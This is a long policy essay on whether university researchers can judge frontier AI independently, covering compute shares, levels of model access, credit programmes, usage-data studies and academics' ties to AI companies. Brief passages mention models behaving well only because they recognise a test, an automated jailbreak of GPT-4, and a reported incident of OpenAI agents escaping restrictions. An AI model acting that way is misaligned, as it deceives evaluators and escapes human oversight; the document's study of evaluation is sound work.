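At the start, the company uses 50 percent of its computing for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Capability advances at a rate proportional to (*xK*)^½, where *x* is the share used for capability research and *K* is the company's total computing, so extra computing brings diminishing returns. Capability also advances faster as the models become better at research. Suppose the company triples its safety share to 15 percent. If it cuts capability research from 50 to 40 percent to do so, progress at a given level of capability and total computing slows to √(40/50), or 89 percent, of its former pace. If it takes the same computing from customers, progress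 continues as before, but customers lose more than a fifth of their share.

Which choice sacrifices less depends on how well the research computers can serve customers once the company reaches its final level of capability and no longer needs them for research. If customers can use those machines at once, delay harms them a lot, and it is better to take the safety computing from customers. If the machines are poorly suited to serving customers, delay does less harm, and capability research should give up some computing as well. In Gan's main case, the switch comes when customers would receive about 64 percent of the computing at the end.

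The model also supports doing safety research early, because early findings reduce every later risk. In one scenario, the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. It falls to 51 percent if customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period to make room for safety research. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These figures depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works, and Gan doesn't present them as forecasts.

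The model treats all safety research alike, so an employee studying her own company's AI system would count as much as an outside professor. A company could therefore meet a minimum share without giving the public any independent opinion. The AI Futures Project's transparency requirement would help outsiders check the work, but the company's staff might still choose the questions.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Gan cites research showing that regulators could verify rules about large training runs by monitoring chips, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or only running one. But telling safety research from capability research is harder, and some work is both. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed share in advance has little downside unless the safety work also speeds up capability.

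If part of the reserved share went to universities, the rule would be easier to check, because an auditor could count the computing hours outsiders received. It could also give universities a lot of computing power. If a company had the equivalent of a million H100s, 1 percent would be 10,000 GPUs, more than Isambard-AI and NAIRR's newer federal chips combined. A body like NAIRR could choose the projects so that the company didn't pick its own critics.

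The location of the GPUs would matter as much as their number. A public cluster can run only models with released weights, while a company's own machines could also run its closed models and unfinished versions saved during training. But the company would have to give outside researchers access to its machines, and its engineers could see what the researchers were doing.

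## Access to frontier models

The fourth premise is that academics can examine the models that matter and publish without permission. University researchers can study a closed model only on the developer's terms, however much computing power they have. Anyone who can pay can already query most released models and write about the answers, but closer examination usually requires the developer's consent, and the developer may want some control over the research in return.

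### What each level of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the access that developers could give outside evaluators by how deeply evaluators can examine the model, how much the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

Researchers with "black-box" access can send a model prompts and read its answers. They can show that it will help someone plan an attack, but not that it never will, because nobody can try every prompt. Refusals from the public version are also hard to interpret, because they may come from a filter around the model, from the model's training or from a lack of ability. A developer can make black-box tests more informative by switching off the filters, supplying a version not trained to refuse, or showing the model's written reasoning.

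"Grey-box" access adds fine-tuning and some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts. To estimate that rate, *p*, by counting answers, with a standard error of a tenth of *p*, an evaluator would need

*n* = (1 − *p*) ÷ (0.1² × *p*) ≈ 100,000 attempts.

A researcher who could see the model's output probabilities could use a single query to find how often it gives a particular answer. This works for one-word answers, but much less well for a long plan, which the model could word in countless ways.

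"White-box" access includes all the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It also includes gradients, which show how a small change in each number would alter the answer, so an evaluator can search systematically for weaknesses. Activations may help reveal whether a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator could look for an internal pattern that appears during tests, suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently.

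A developer can offer all of this through an interface and keep the weights on its own servers. If the evaluator has her own copy of the weights, the developer can't watch her experiments or stop them.

| Access | A safety question it can help answer | How academics usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Will the product help a user plan a cyberattack? | By paying, or with company credits |
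| Fine-tuning | Has safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it? | On open-weight models, and on some closed ones through cloud services |
| Internal activations | Does the model behave well only because it recognises a test? | On open-weight models |
| Weights | Could someone with a copy remove the safeguards? | On open-weight models |
| Training data | Did the developer leave out text about dangerous viruses, as it claims? | From the few developers that publish their data |
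| Unreleased model | Should the company release it at all? | By invitation |

Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and a little information may be enough to evaluate a minor update, while evaluating a model that is much more capable than earlier ones may require white-box access and much fuller information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

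Companies have reasons to be careful about access, because outsiders can use a model's probabilities to work out details of its design, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version that never refuses requests. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and supervised work on their premises. But those controls also give a company more power over the evaluator's work.

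### Credits and free seats

OpenAI and Anthropic both give safety researchers credits for their public models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* sets the limit at $1,000. At $10 an attempt, the price assumed earlier for long tasks, that would pay for 100 attempts. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would have a less than 10 percent chance of appearing in those 100. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credits, so an applicant who just misses a review could wait more than four months.

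OpenAI and Anthropic choose which researchers receive credits to use their models. OpenAI checks whether a proposal fits its research priorities, and its *Researcher Access Program application* lists subjects such as alignment, fairness, misuse and economic effects. The company is especially interested in researchers with little money. Anthropic supports safety topics that it considers a high priority, and its External Researcher Access Program excludes unreleased models. The companies are choosing whom to subsidise rather than who can test their products, because academics who are refused credits can still buy them. That option is less useful to researchers at poor universities.

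Both companies spend more on helping academics use AI in their own fields. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project and 10,000 free or discounted seats (individual accounts on a shared subscription). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that OpenAI planned to give 100,000 researchers free access to advanced ChatGPT features, starting with 10,000. Under the November terms in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, a successful applicant gets three seats for up to 12 months, and OpenAI may study how the researchers use them.

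A seat lets an academic use the product much as any customer would. It can speed up her work, but it gives her no deeper access to the model. OpenAI's list of eligible fields ranges from biology to physics but omits the social sciences, so a psychologist who studies how chatbots affect their users may not qualify. Anthropic's list also emphasises natural science, mathematics and engineering.

### What the terms forbid

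Researchers have to follow the same rules as other customers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five companies prohibited some kind of platform abuse, which often included getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers have to try to do this to test how strong the safeguards are.

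Other rules could affect research on people. Anthropic prohibited most systems that infer emotions, and OpenAI prohibited classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restricted passing a chatbot off as a person, which could affect psychologists, who sometimes mislead participants during an experiment and explain afterwards. Davidson and colleagues argue that academics have to guess whether such rules apply to them. Their comparison shows what companies could punish but not how often companies do so, because they did not interview any affected researchers.

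Researchers who join a company's programme can still lose their accounts, and the company whose model they are examining makes that decision. Anthropic tells participants in its science programme that they get no exemption for deliberately testing its safeguards, and that it will act as usual if too many of their prompts break its rules. OpenAI tells safety researchers who think it has suspended them by mistake to appeal through its own help centre.

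Under its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on weaknesses and bias in its models and does not require prior approval. It asks researchers to report security problems immediately, and may act to protect users when a paper concerns security or misuse. Academics who rely on the public interface are therefore more likely to have trouble running an experiment than publishing the results.

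### The gap between an award and its use

An academic who wins access may still be unable to use it because their university has not approved the intended research. Lavinda (2026) calls this the "authorization gap" in *After the Award*. Lavinda, who works in a chemistry department, examined ten schemes open to academics in September 2026. Six were from OpenAI and Anthropic, three were from universities or groups of universities, and the tenth was NAIRR.

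Lavinda expected the ten schemes to have many hidden requirements but found only three in total. Nine schemes stated who could apply, but six did not specify how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether anybody used it. In eight or nine, the public terms did not establish that a winner could start work without further action by her institution.

The range reflects two separate readings of the documents, both with help from AI models. Lavinda measured how well the readings agreed with Cohen's kappa:

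*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 1 for the length of access but only 0.275 for whether a winner could start directly, so the second finding is much less reliable.

Lavinda also described an award of 25 seats at an American university that required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the seats with public scientific data, and received an automatic ticket number but no substantive reply within 18 days. One case can't show how common such delays are, and 18 days is not long for university administration. But free access lasts a year, and researchers may lose part of it waiting for permission to begin.

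The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* shows that a university can make the process easier by explaining to heads of research groups who qualifies for the seats and how to apply. Universities with lawyers and AI specialists on their staff will probably approve such work sooner, which adds to the advantage they already have in computing. Lavinda wants access schemes to report how many awards lead to actual use and how long that takes.

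### Independence by permission

The clearest account of academics working with a company's private data comes from social media. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to work with outside academics to study how its platforms affected that year's American election. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose 15 colleagues. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. Meta also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the work and comment on it publicly (Facebook, 2020).

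Wagner sat in on 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In *Science* in 2023, he concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for others. He wrote that the academics had "independence by permission", a phrase Hendrix (2023) asked him to explain in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

The academics had the final say over the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results. But Meta kept the raw data on individual users, and its employees ran the analyses, as CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* explains. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also stopped the academics from inventing new features to see whether these would reduce polarisation, though they could test changes such as showing posts in chronological order.

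They also relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One group wanted data on who followed whom on the platforms and believed Meta had refused to provide it. After *Science* accepted its paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the group could have used network data, and that another group on the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

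Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on users' feeds first, and expected these to show small effects. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner suggests that Meta may have wanted the first headlines to weaken the case for regulation. But the academics had their own reasons to agree, because these experiments were also the quickest to analyse. A later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, also found no detectable effect on polarisation or turnout from removing political advertisements from users' feeds for six weeks, so the early results were not simply a selection that favoured Meta.

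Meta could also describe the results as it liked. Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the first four papers added to research showing little evidence that its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner told Hendrix that this claim went beyond the findings, and that *Science* had also objected.

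In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger raised the more basic problem that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies. The problem is at least as serious for studies of AI models, which developers replace within months. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need lasting access to old versions of a model so that others can check their results.

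### Studying conversations with chatbots

In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the nonprofit METR study its usage data (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations but did not see the conversations themselves. Claude read each one and answered the researchers' questions about it, such as whether the assistant ever disagreed with the user. Anthropic's software then grouped similar answers, dropped small groups to protect privacy, and counted the rest.

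The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. Academics could not easily have discovered this without the company, because public collections of conversations overrepresent casual use.

Anthropic could review the groups' work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules. The researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), its staff altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the categories in each study and explained why. They also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its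 wording had produced misleading results. The company later asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of its methods.

These are fairly narrow grounds for interference, but the researchers could not check Claude's answers against the conversations. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset. Some that worked there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to Anthropic's data. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if prompted to look for one, which would make the company look worse than it should. Claude may also miss real faults, since if it fails to detect that it is flattering a user, it may fail again when it reads the conversation for a researcher.

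OpenAI (2026) asked economists in June to propose studies of its usage data. It offered a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant, and required a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers keep control of design and analysis, but must share interim findings and publish through "the agreed OpenAI review path". That review covers accuracy, privacy, the law and "appropriate context", a term vague enough that OpenAI could use it to ask for a more favourable presentation.

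| | Meta election studies | Anthropic pilot | OpenAI economics scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the researchers | Two outside professors chose most of the team | Anthropic, from groups it knew | OpenAI |
| Who paid | Meta, though the academics took no money | Anthropic paid for the data analysis | OpenAI pays grants |
| Who chose the questions | The academics, with Meta closely involved | The researchers | The researchers, but OpenAI favours its own priorities |
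| Who worked with the raw data | Meta's staff | Claude, on Anthropic's servers | OpenAI keeps conversations private |
| What the company could review | Privacy and legal compliance | Privacy, misuse, confidentiality and accuracy | Privacy, law, accuracy and context |

Wagner thinks that to be truly independent, researchers would need raw data, some outside funding and control over which work comes first. Neither AI scheme gives researchers raw data. The Anthropic pilot gave them more say over their questions than the Meta project did, but it was small, and Anthropic found it slow and expensive to run. The company has not decided whether it can expand the pilot.

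### Losing access

Universities can also lose permission they already have. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose access to important technologies, including AI, because the country depends on foreign suppliers. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reports that the MPs pointed to recent American restrictions and asked ministers for an overall plan. A foreign government could therefore stop a university's research even if the company supplying the model wanted it to continue.

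Companies can restrict or end the access they offer researchers. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to test unreleased models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed the company to review researchers' prompts and withdraw features without notice. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) allows the company to close its offer of free seats at any time, although research groups that have already joined normally keep their price for the full year.

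Some models or abilities never reach most academics. Anthropic has given selected safety researchers access to its models since 2022, before it began selling Claude, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. It now reserves unreleased models for a very small number of testing partners. Its Fable models also block professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers could help someone cause harm. For now, researchers in biology and chemistry have to use its Opus models, while Anthropic and the US government set up a programme to give vetted life scientists access to its Mythos models.

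Such restrictions make sense if a model could help someone produce a weapon, but they also block many of the people best able to judge how dangerous its biological knowledge is. Vetted access may also carry legal risks. Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, a customer that breaks the rules must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim as a result. University lawyers may be slow to accept this term, which would widen the gap Lavinda describes.

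### Open-weight models as substitutes

Academics can avoid most of these restrictions by using open-weight models, since no company can take back a copy that a researcher has downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) opposes publishing the weights of the most capable models but accepts that open weights make independent audits and repeatable research possible.

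An open-weight model is a good substitute for a closed one when a weakness is likely to be common to many models. The researchers who used the Center for AI Safety's cluster to bypass GPT-4's safeguards developed their attack on open-weight models, where they could compute gradients, and then found that it also worked on closed models. Finding the same weakness in models from several developers makes it more likely that a closed model has it too. But developers often train on similar data, so their models may share a fault that another model lacks.

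An open-weight substitute is much less useful for questions about a particular product. A regulator cannot learn from a study of an open-weight model whether a closed model's filters work, what its developer left out of the training data or how its customers use it. The strongest closed models may also have dangerous abilities that no open-weight model has yet, and a regulator deciding whether a company may release a new model needs to know about those.

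Toh and Jain propose keeping the weights of the most capable models private because anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from a public copy. Tests of the original then reveal little about the altered versions people use. They would let national institutes or another independent body decide who could use which models, and would require controlled access for auditors and red-teamers. If governments adopted the restriction without the access requirement, academics would lose the only frontier models they can examine without a company's permission.

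### Safe harbour

The fourth premise therefore holds for open-weight models and, at some legal risk, for products on public sale, but not for unreleased models or for the internal workings and training data of closed models.

Stanford HAI's proposed safe harbour would reduce the legal risk. OpenAI already has a policy on reporting security flaws that defines good faith, according to its *Terms & policies*. But research on whether a chatbot makes its users lonely would not obviously count as looking for a security flaw. Davidson and colleagues propose adding a standard "Research Use" clause to companies' terms, which would allow genuine research on sensitive subjects if it has proper ethical oversight.

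Companies could reasonably object that criminals would pretend to be researchers. Universities could confirm who their staff are, and their ethics boards could approve projects in advance, though many boards would need technical advice to recognise an experiment that might reveal a dangerous method. If a company alone decided who was acting in good faith, academics would still depend on its permission.

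A safe harbour would let a researcher attack the public version of a model without losing her account, but it would not deepen her access. She still could not fine-tune a closed model or see its activations unless the developer offered this.

### A legal right to data

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators vet researchers who want to study broad risks from very large online platforms and search engines, such as harm to elections or public health. The regulators can then require the companies to provide data. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides whether the objection is valid.

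In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues thought it unclear whether the act covered language models. A similar law written for AI companies would address some of Wagner's criticisms, since the company could no longer choose the researchers or the order of their work. Researchers would still have to know what to request, so the law could require companies to publish a list of the records they keep. Such a list might have prevented the confusion over Meta's network data.

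Privacy would be harder to protect than on social media, because people tell chatbots things they would never post publicly. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the categories published in its pilot, and they failed. This offers some reassurance, but the pilot protected users by withholding their conversations. A right to raw data would need other safeguards, such as secure rooms where vetted researchers could read a sample.

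Usage data shows what people have done with a model, but not what it might do for a skilled attacker or whether it recognises when it is being tested. To answer those questions, academics would need a right to use the model itself, perhaps through an interface that let them fine-tune it and read its activations. Secure computing systems can let outsiders analyse a model without obtaining a copy, but Charnock and colleagues think these need to become more efficient and easier to run before companies can use them widely.

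### Access through government institutes

Academics could also work through a government AI institute. A professor might join its staff for a few weeks to test an unreleased model, or send the institute an experiment to run. The institute could check her background and protect the developer's secrets, and she would not have to negotiate with each company.

A professor who gained access to frontier models through the British institute would have no better access than the institute itself. The institute's time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less than a quarter of the 20 business days in the European code, and its access depends on agreements that developers could end. Officials might also stop her from publishing a result that concerned national security, so she would need a government's permission instead of a company's.

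An institute has more bargaining power than a single university. It could ask companies to reserve some testing time for academics selected by the institute rather than the company, and to agree before the work begins on the grounds for withholding results. Companies would find it harder to refuse if the institute had a legal right to test their models.

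## Consulting, joint appointments and departures to AI companies

The fifth premise is that the people and centres judging AI models are independent of the companies that build them. A professor can have personal ties to a company that has never funded her research. Some professors advise AI companies for a fee or split their time between a university and a company. Many have students who hope to work for one, and a growing number are leaving for company jobs themselves.

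### How a tie can affect judgement

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses a standard definition of a conflict of interest. A person has one if others rely on her judgement and she has an interest that tends to make it less reliable. She has the conflict even if she doesn't let that interest affect her judgement.

| Tie | Why a professor might go easy on the company |
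|---|---|
| Consulting fees | The company may not renew her contract |
| Shares or options | Bad news about a model could make them worth less |
| Joint appointment | The company pays part of her income and controls part of her research |
| Board seat | She shares responsibility for the company's decisions and must keep its secrets |
| Start-up | Her firm may want the company as a customer, investor or buyer |
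| Student internships | A harsh paper might cost her students their places |
| Hope of a later job | Managers may remember what she published |

These ties can also make a professor too harsh on the company's competitors.

Companies can also influence a field without changing anyone's mind. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe "industrial selection", in which a company supports researchers whose methods and views already suit it. Suppose ten researchers study whether chatbots harm their users, and each publishes two papers a year. Five run short experiments, which find harm 10 percent of the time, and five run long studies, which find it 50 percent of the time, so 6 of their 20 papers, or 30 percent, report harm. A company then offers data and collaborators to the five who run short experiments, and their output doubles.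 Now 7 of 30 papers, or 23 percent, report harm, although every researcher is as honest as before.

### What university rules cover

American research universities commonly let full-time professors spend about one day a week on outside work. Stanford has long allowed 13 days a quarter. The limit protects time for teaching and research, but it doesn't cap income. A professor who charged $3,000 a day would earn $117,000 for 39 days of work over three quarters. Joint appointments and leave usually fall outside the limit because the university agrees to them separately.

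Professors also have to tell their university about outside interests above a certain value. One widely copied threshold comes from the US Public Health Service, which funds most federal medical research. Researchers with its grants must report when a year's payments from a listed company, plus any shares they hold in it, total more than $5,000. They must also report shares of any value in an unlisted company if the interest relates to their university work.

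If officials decide that an interest could affect the research, they write a management plan. The plan might require the professor to disclose the tie in her papers, let a colleague analyse the data, or sell her shares. It might also assign a second supervisor to any student who works for her start-up.

A professor who consults for an AI company reports it to her university, which often keeps the fee, the contract and the plan for managing the conflict of interest confidential. The US Public Health Service requires universities to release some details of the conflicts they find in research it funds, but much AI safety research has other funders. Readers of her work may therefore learn about the contract only if she mentions it.

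Universities also have reasons to encourage the industry ties they are supposed to police. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), Harvard launched its Catalyst Professorships in 2024 to help professors maintain relationships with the private sector. Two of the first three holders work in AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak also has a technical post at OpenAI, and the physicist Michael Brenner does AI research for Google. Harvard approved these open arrangements, so its rules on outside work do not stop a professor from working for a company whose models other academics are trying to judge.

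### What researchers have measured

Bosten and Kleinberg studied 58,687 papers from the main archive of research on natural language processing (NLP), published between 2000 and 2024. They used software to sort the authors' stated affiliations into companies and non-profit institutions such as universities. In 27.65 percent of the papers, at least one author had a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 percent in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. It was highest at EMNLP, a leading conference, at 35 percent, and lowest at workshops, at 18 percent.

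Bosten and Kleinberg count every paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest, including 1,574 papers written entirely by company staff. Without those, about 25 percent of the papers had both university and company authors. This figure includes professors who only wrote a paper with a company employee, but leaves out those who own shares or consult without listing the company as an affiliation. It is therefore a better measure of how closely universities and companies work together than of how many professors have a financial interest in a company.

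In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for industry ties beyond the affiliations listed on papers. For 295 papers about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, they searched public records on all 1,210 authors for funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, employment at those companies, or earlier papers with their staff. They counted a tie if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which ranged from three to five years.

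They found ties for 49 percent of papers but only 21 percent of authors. These figures are compatible because one tied author is enough to give a paper a tie. If ties were spread at random, a paper with four authors would have a

1 − 0.79⁴ = 61 percent

chance of including at least one tied author. In fact, long relationships with companies were concentrated in a small group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted how many years each author had received funding from each company or collaborated with it. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the total. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie, so a regulator looking for an experienced expert without one would have had few to choose from.

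Only 20 percent of papers disclosed a tie in their affiliations, acknowledgements or statement of competing interests. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, the researchers judged that 42 percent had one that the journal's policy covered. The most common kind was past collaboration, which some authors may not have thought worth mentioning.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found ties for 34 percent of the 80 academic editors and about 30 percent of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals published. Allowing for anonymous reviewers, they estimate that only one paper in five had no author, editor or reviewer with ties. That estimate is less certain than the others because it assumes that the reviewers who agreed to be named were typical.

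The study probably undercounts funding. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They also could not consistently identify consulting, shares or board seats. The researchers declared that Google and Meta had paid for accommodation at conferences two of them attended, and that Microsoft had given money and computing credits to the centre where those two work.

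Papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the others. Ties were unusually common in research on how users spread misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users. Companies may have changed what academics studied, or they may have chosen academics who were already studying topics the companies liked.

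In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Their count predates ChatGPT, so it is useful as a historical baseline but not as a measure of current ties.

None of these three studies measured AI safety faculty. The rate of industry ties could be higher in AI safety than in social media research, because a few companies control the most important models and hire many of the field's students, or lower, because charities fund much of the field. A researcher could repeat the social media study using a list of AI safety professors and their CVs, but counting consultants and shareholders would require the universities' confidential files.

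### Zico Kolter and OpenAI

Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and has sat on OpenAI's board since 2024. He is an expert on making AI models resist deliberate attacks. In 2023, before he joined the board, his team published the automatic attack described earlier, which showed that GPT-4's safeguards could be bypassed.

Kolter chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led an earlier version of the committee, and Fortune (2024) reported that his removal seemed to be a response to conflict-of-interest concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that the four-person committee could stop the release of any system it considered unsafe. In October 2025, regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight part of their agreements allowing OpenAI to restructure.

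The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, and supervises safety throughout OpenAI. Kolter is a non-voting observer on the company's own board, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. This gives him some distance from the business, but he still helps govern the organisation whose models he judges.

Kolter is also co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan, an AI security company, and chief expert at the engineering firm Bosch, according to his biography for a technology conference, Datadog's *Zico Kolter*. Gray Swan could sell its services to OpenAI or to OpenAI's competitors. If it ranked their models by safety, readers would need to know that one of its founders oversees safety at OpenAI.

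As a department head at Carnegie Mellon, Kolter can influence who gets hired and promoted, so a junior researcher there might hesitate to publish an attack on OpenAI's latest model. He therefore has a reason to stay out of decisions about such a person's career, though this is not evidence that he has interfered in any.

In September 2026 OpenAI faced criticism after its AI agents escaped their restrictions and entered outside computer systems. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report, noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its safety work. Kolter may have pressed the company hard in private, but the public did not hear from a leading expert on AI security who might otherwise have explained what had gone wrong.

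### Christopher Stubbs and Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of outsiders who can elect a majority of the company's board. On 21 October 2026 Anthropic announced that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, had joined the trust. Stubbs helped show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the company praised his record of following evidence even when it went against prevailing opinion. He has experience running large scientific projects, but AI safety is not his research field.

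According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested". They own no shares in Anthropic, and Quartz (2026) reports that their pay covers only their time and service. Stubbs therefore has much less to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value than an employee with shares. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026), so managers do not decide whether he stays.

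The trust agreement is not public, however, so it is hard to know how secure the trustees' power is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees could together overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Stubbs's work at Harvard creates a more immediate conflict. Until October he was senior adviser on generative AI to the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and he had helped it get access to Anthropic's Claude. His appointment to the trust was announced less than three weeks after Harvard said he was leaving that job. The Harvard Crimson did not report that one role led to the other. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI while Harvard is paying for commercial models, so he could be advising a customer and helping to oversee one of its suppliers. He could avoid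 most of this conflict by taking no part in decisions about Anthropic or its competitors.

Harvard replaced him as adviser with Douglas Finkbeiner, who also had a tie to Anthropic, having spent the previous year on leave working with the company. People who know the technology well enough to advise a university often learned about it from the companies that sell it.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a law professor at Stanford, also moved from the trust to the company. He became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He was also a senior fellow at Stanford HAI, the institute that argues for universities as a counterweight to companies, and has sat on Harvard's highest governing body since 2019. His move shows that a trustee with no shares can still benefit financially by later taking a job at the company, though nobody has shown that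 this prospect affected his work as a trustee.

### What these seats add

Kolter's committee can delay a release, which gives it more power than an outside critic who has to publish a report and hope that a company responds. Its members can also ask about unfinished models and private incident reports that no academic could otherwise see. If professors refused these posts, companies might fill them with investors or former executives who knew less about AI and had more to gain from a quick launch.

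Paul Christiano joined Kolter's committee in September 2026 and explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He had helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, worked at OpenAI until 2021, and later joined the US government's AI testing centre. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but he thought OpenAI could still reduce it significantly. He also said that joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge all developers by behaviour they can verify.

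A professor who sits on a company's advisory committee usually cannot publish what he learns there, so the public cannot check his conclusions. The company also benefits from his reputation whether or not it takes his advice. These seats may well make companies safer, but they can't replace an independent university evaluation, and a professor who holds such a seat should not lead an evaluation of the same company.

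### Departures to companies

Some professors give up their university work entirely. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, AI researchers who move permanently from academia to industry write 65 percent fewer papers a year after the move. They earn 63 percent more than similar researchers who change jobs within academia, and produce far more patents. The rise in departures came mainly from young researchers joining large firms that were at least 20 years old. OpenAI and Anthropic are younger than that, so the averages may not describe the people who join them.

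Several prominent academics left universities for AI companies in 2026. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois both went to Meta in July, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Both had worked on testing whether language models are trustworthy, the kind of research an independent evaluator would need. The same month, Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician, won one of his field's highest awards and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economists since May to study AI's effect on jobs.

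Business schools have lost people too. The dean of Stanford's Graduate School of Business told an interviewer "I worry" about losing professors to AI companies, and two of the school's professors are away this year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). These examples show that companies can attract senior people from many departments, but not what share of AI safety professors have left. Measuring that share would require following a fixed list of professors over several years and counting new appointments as well as departures.

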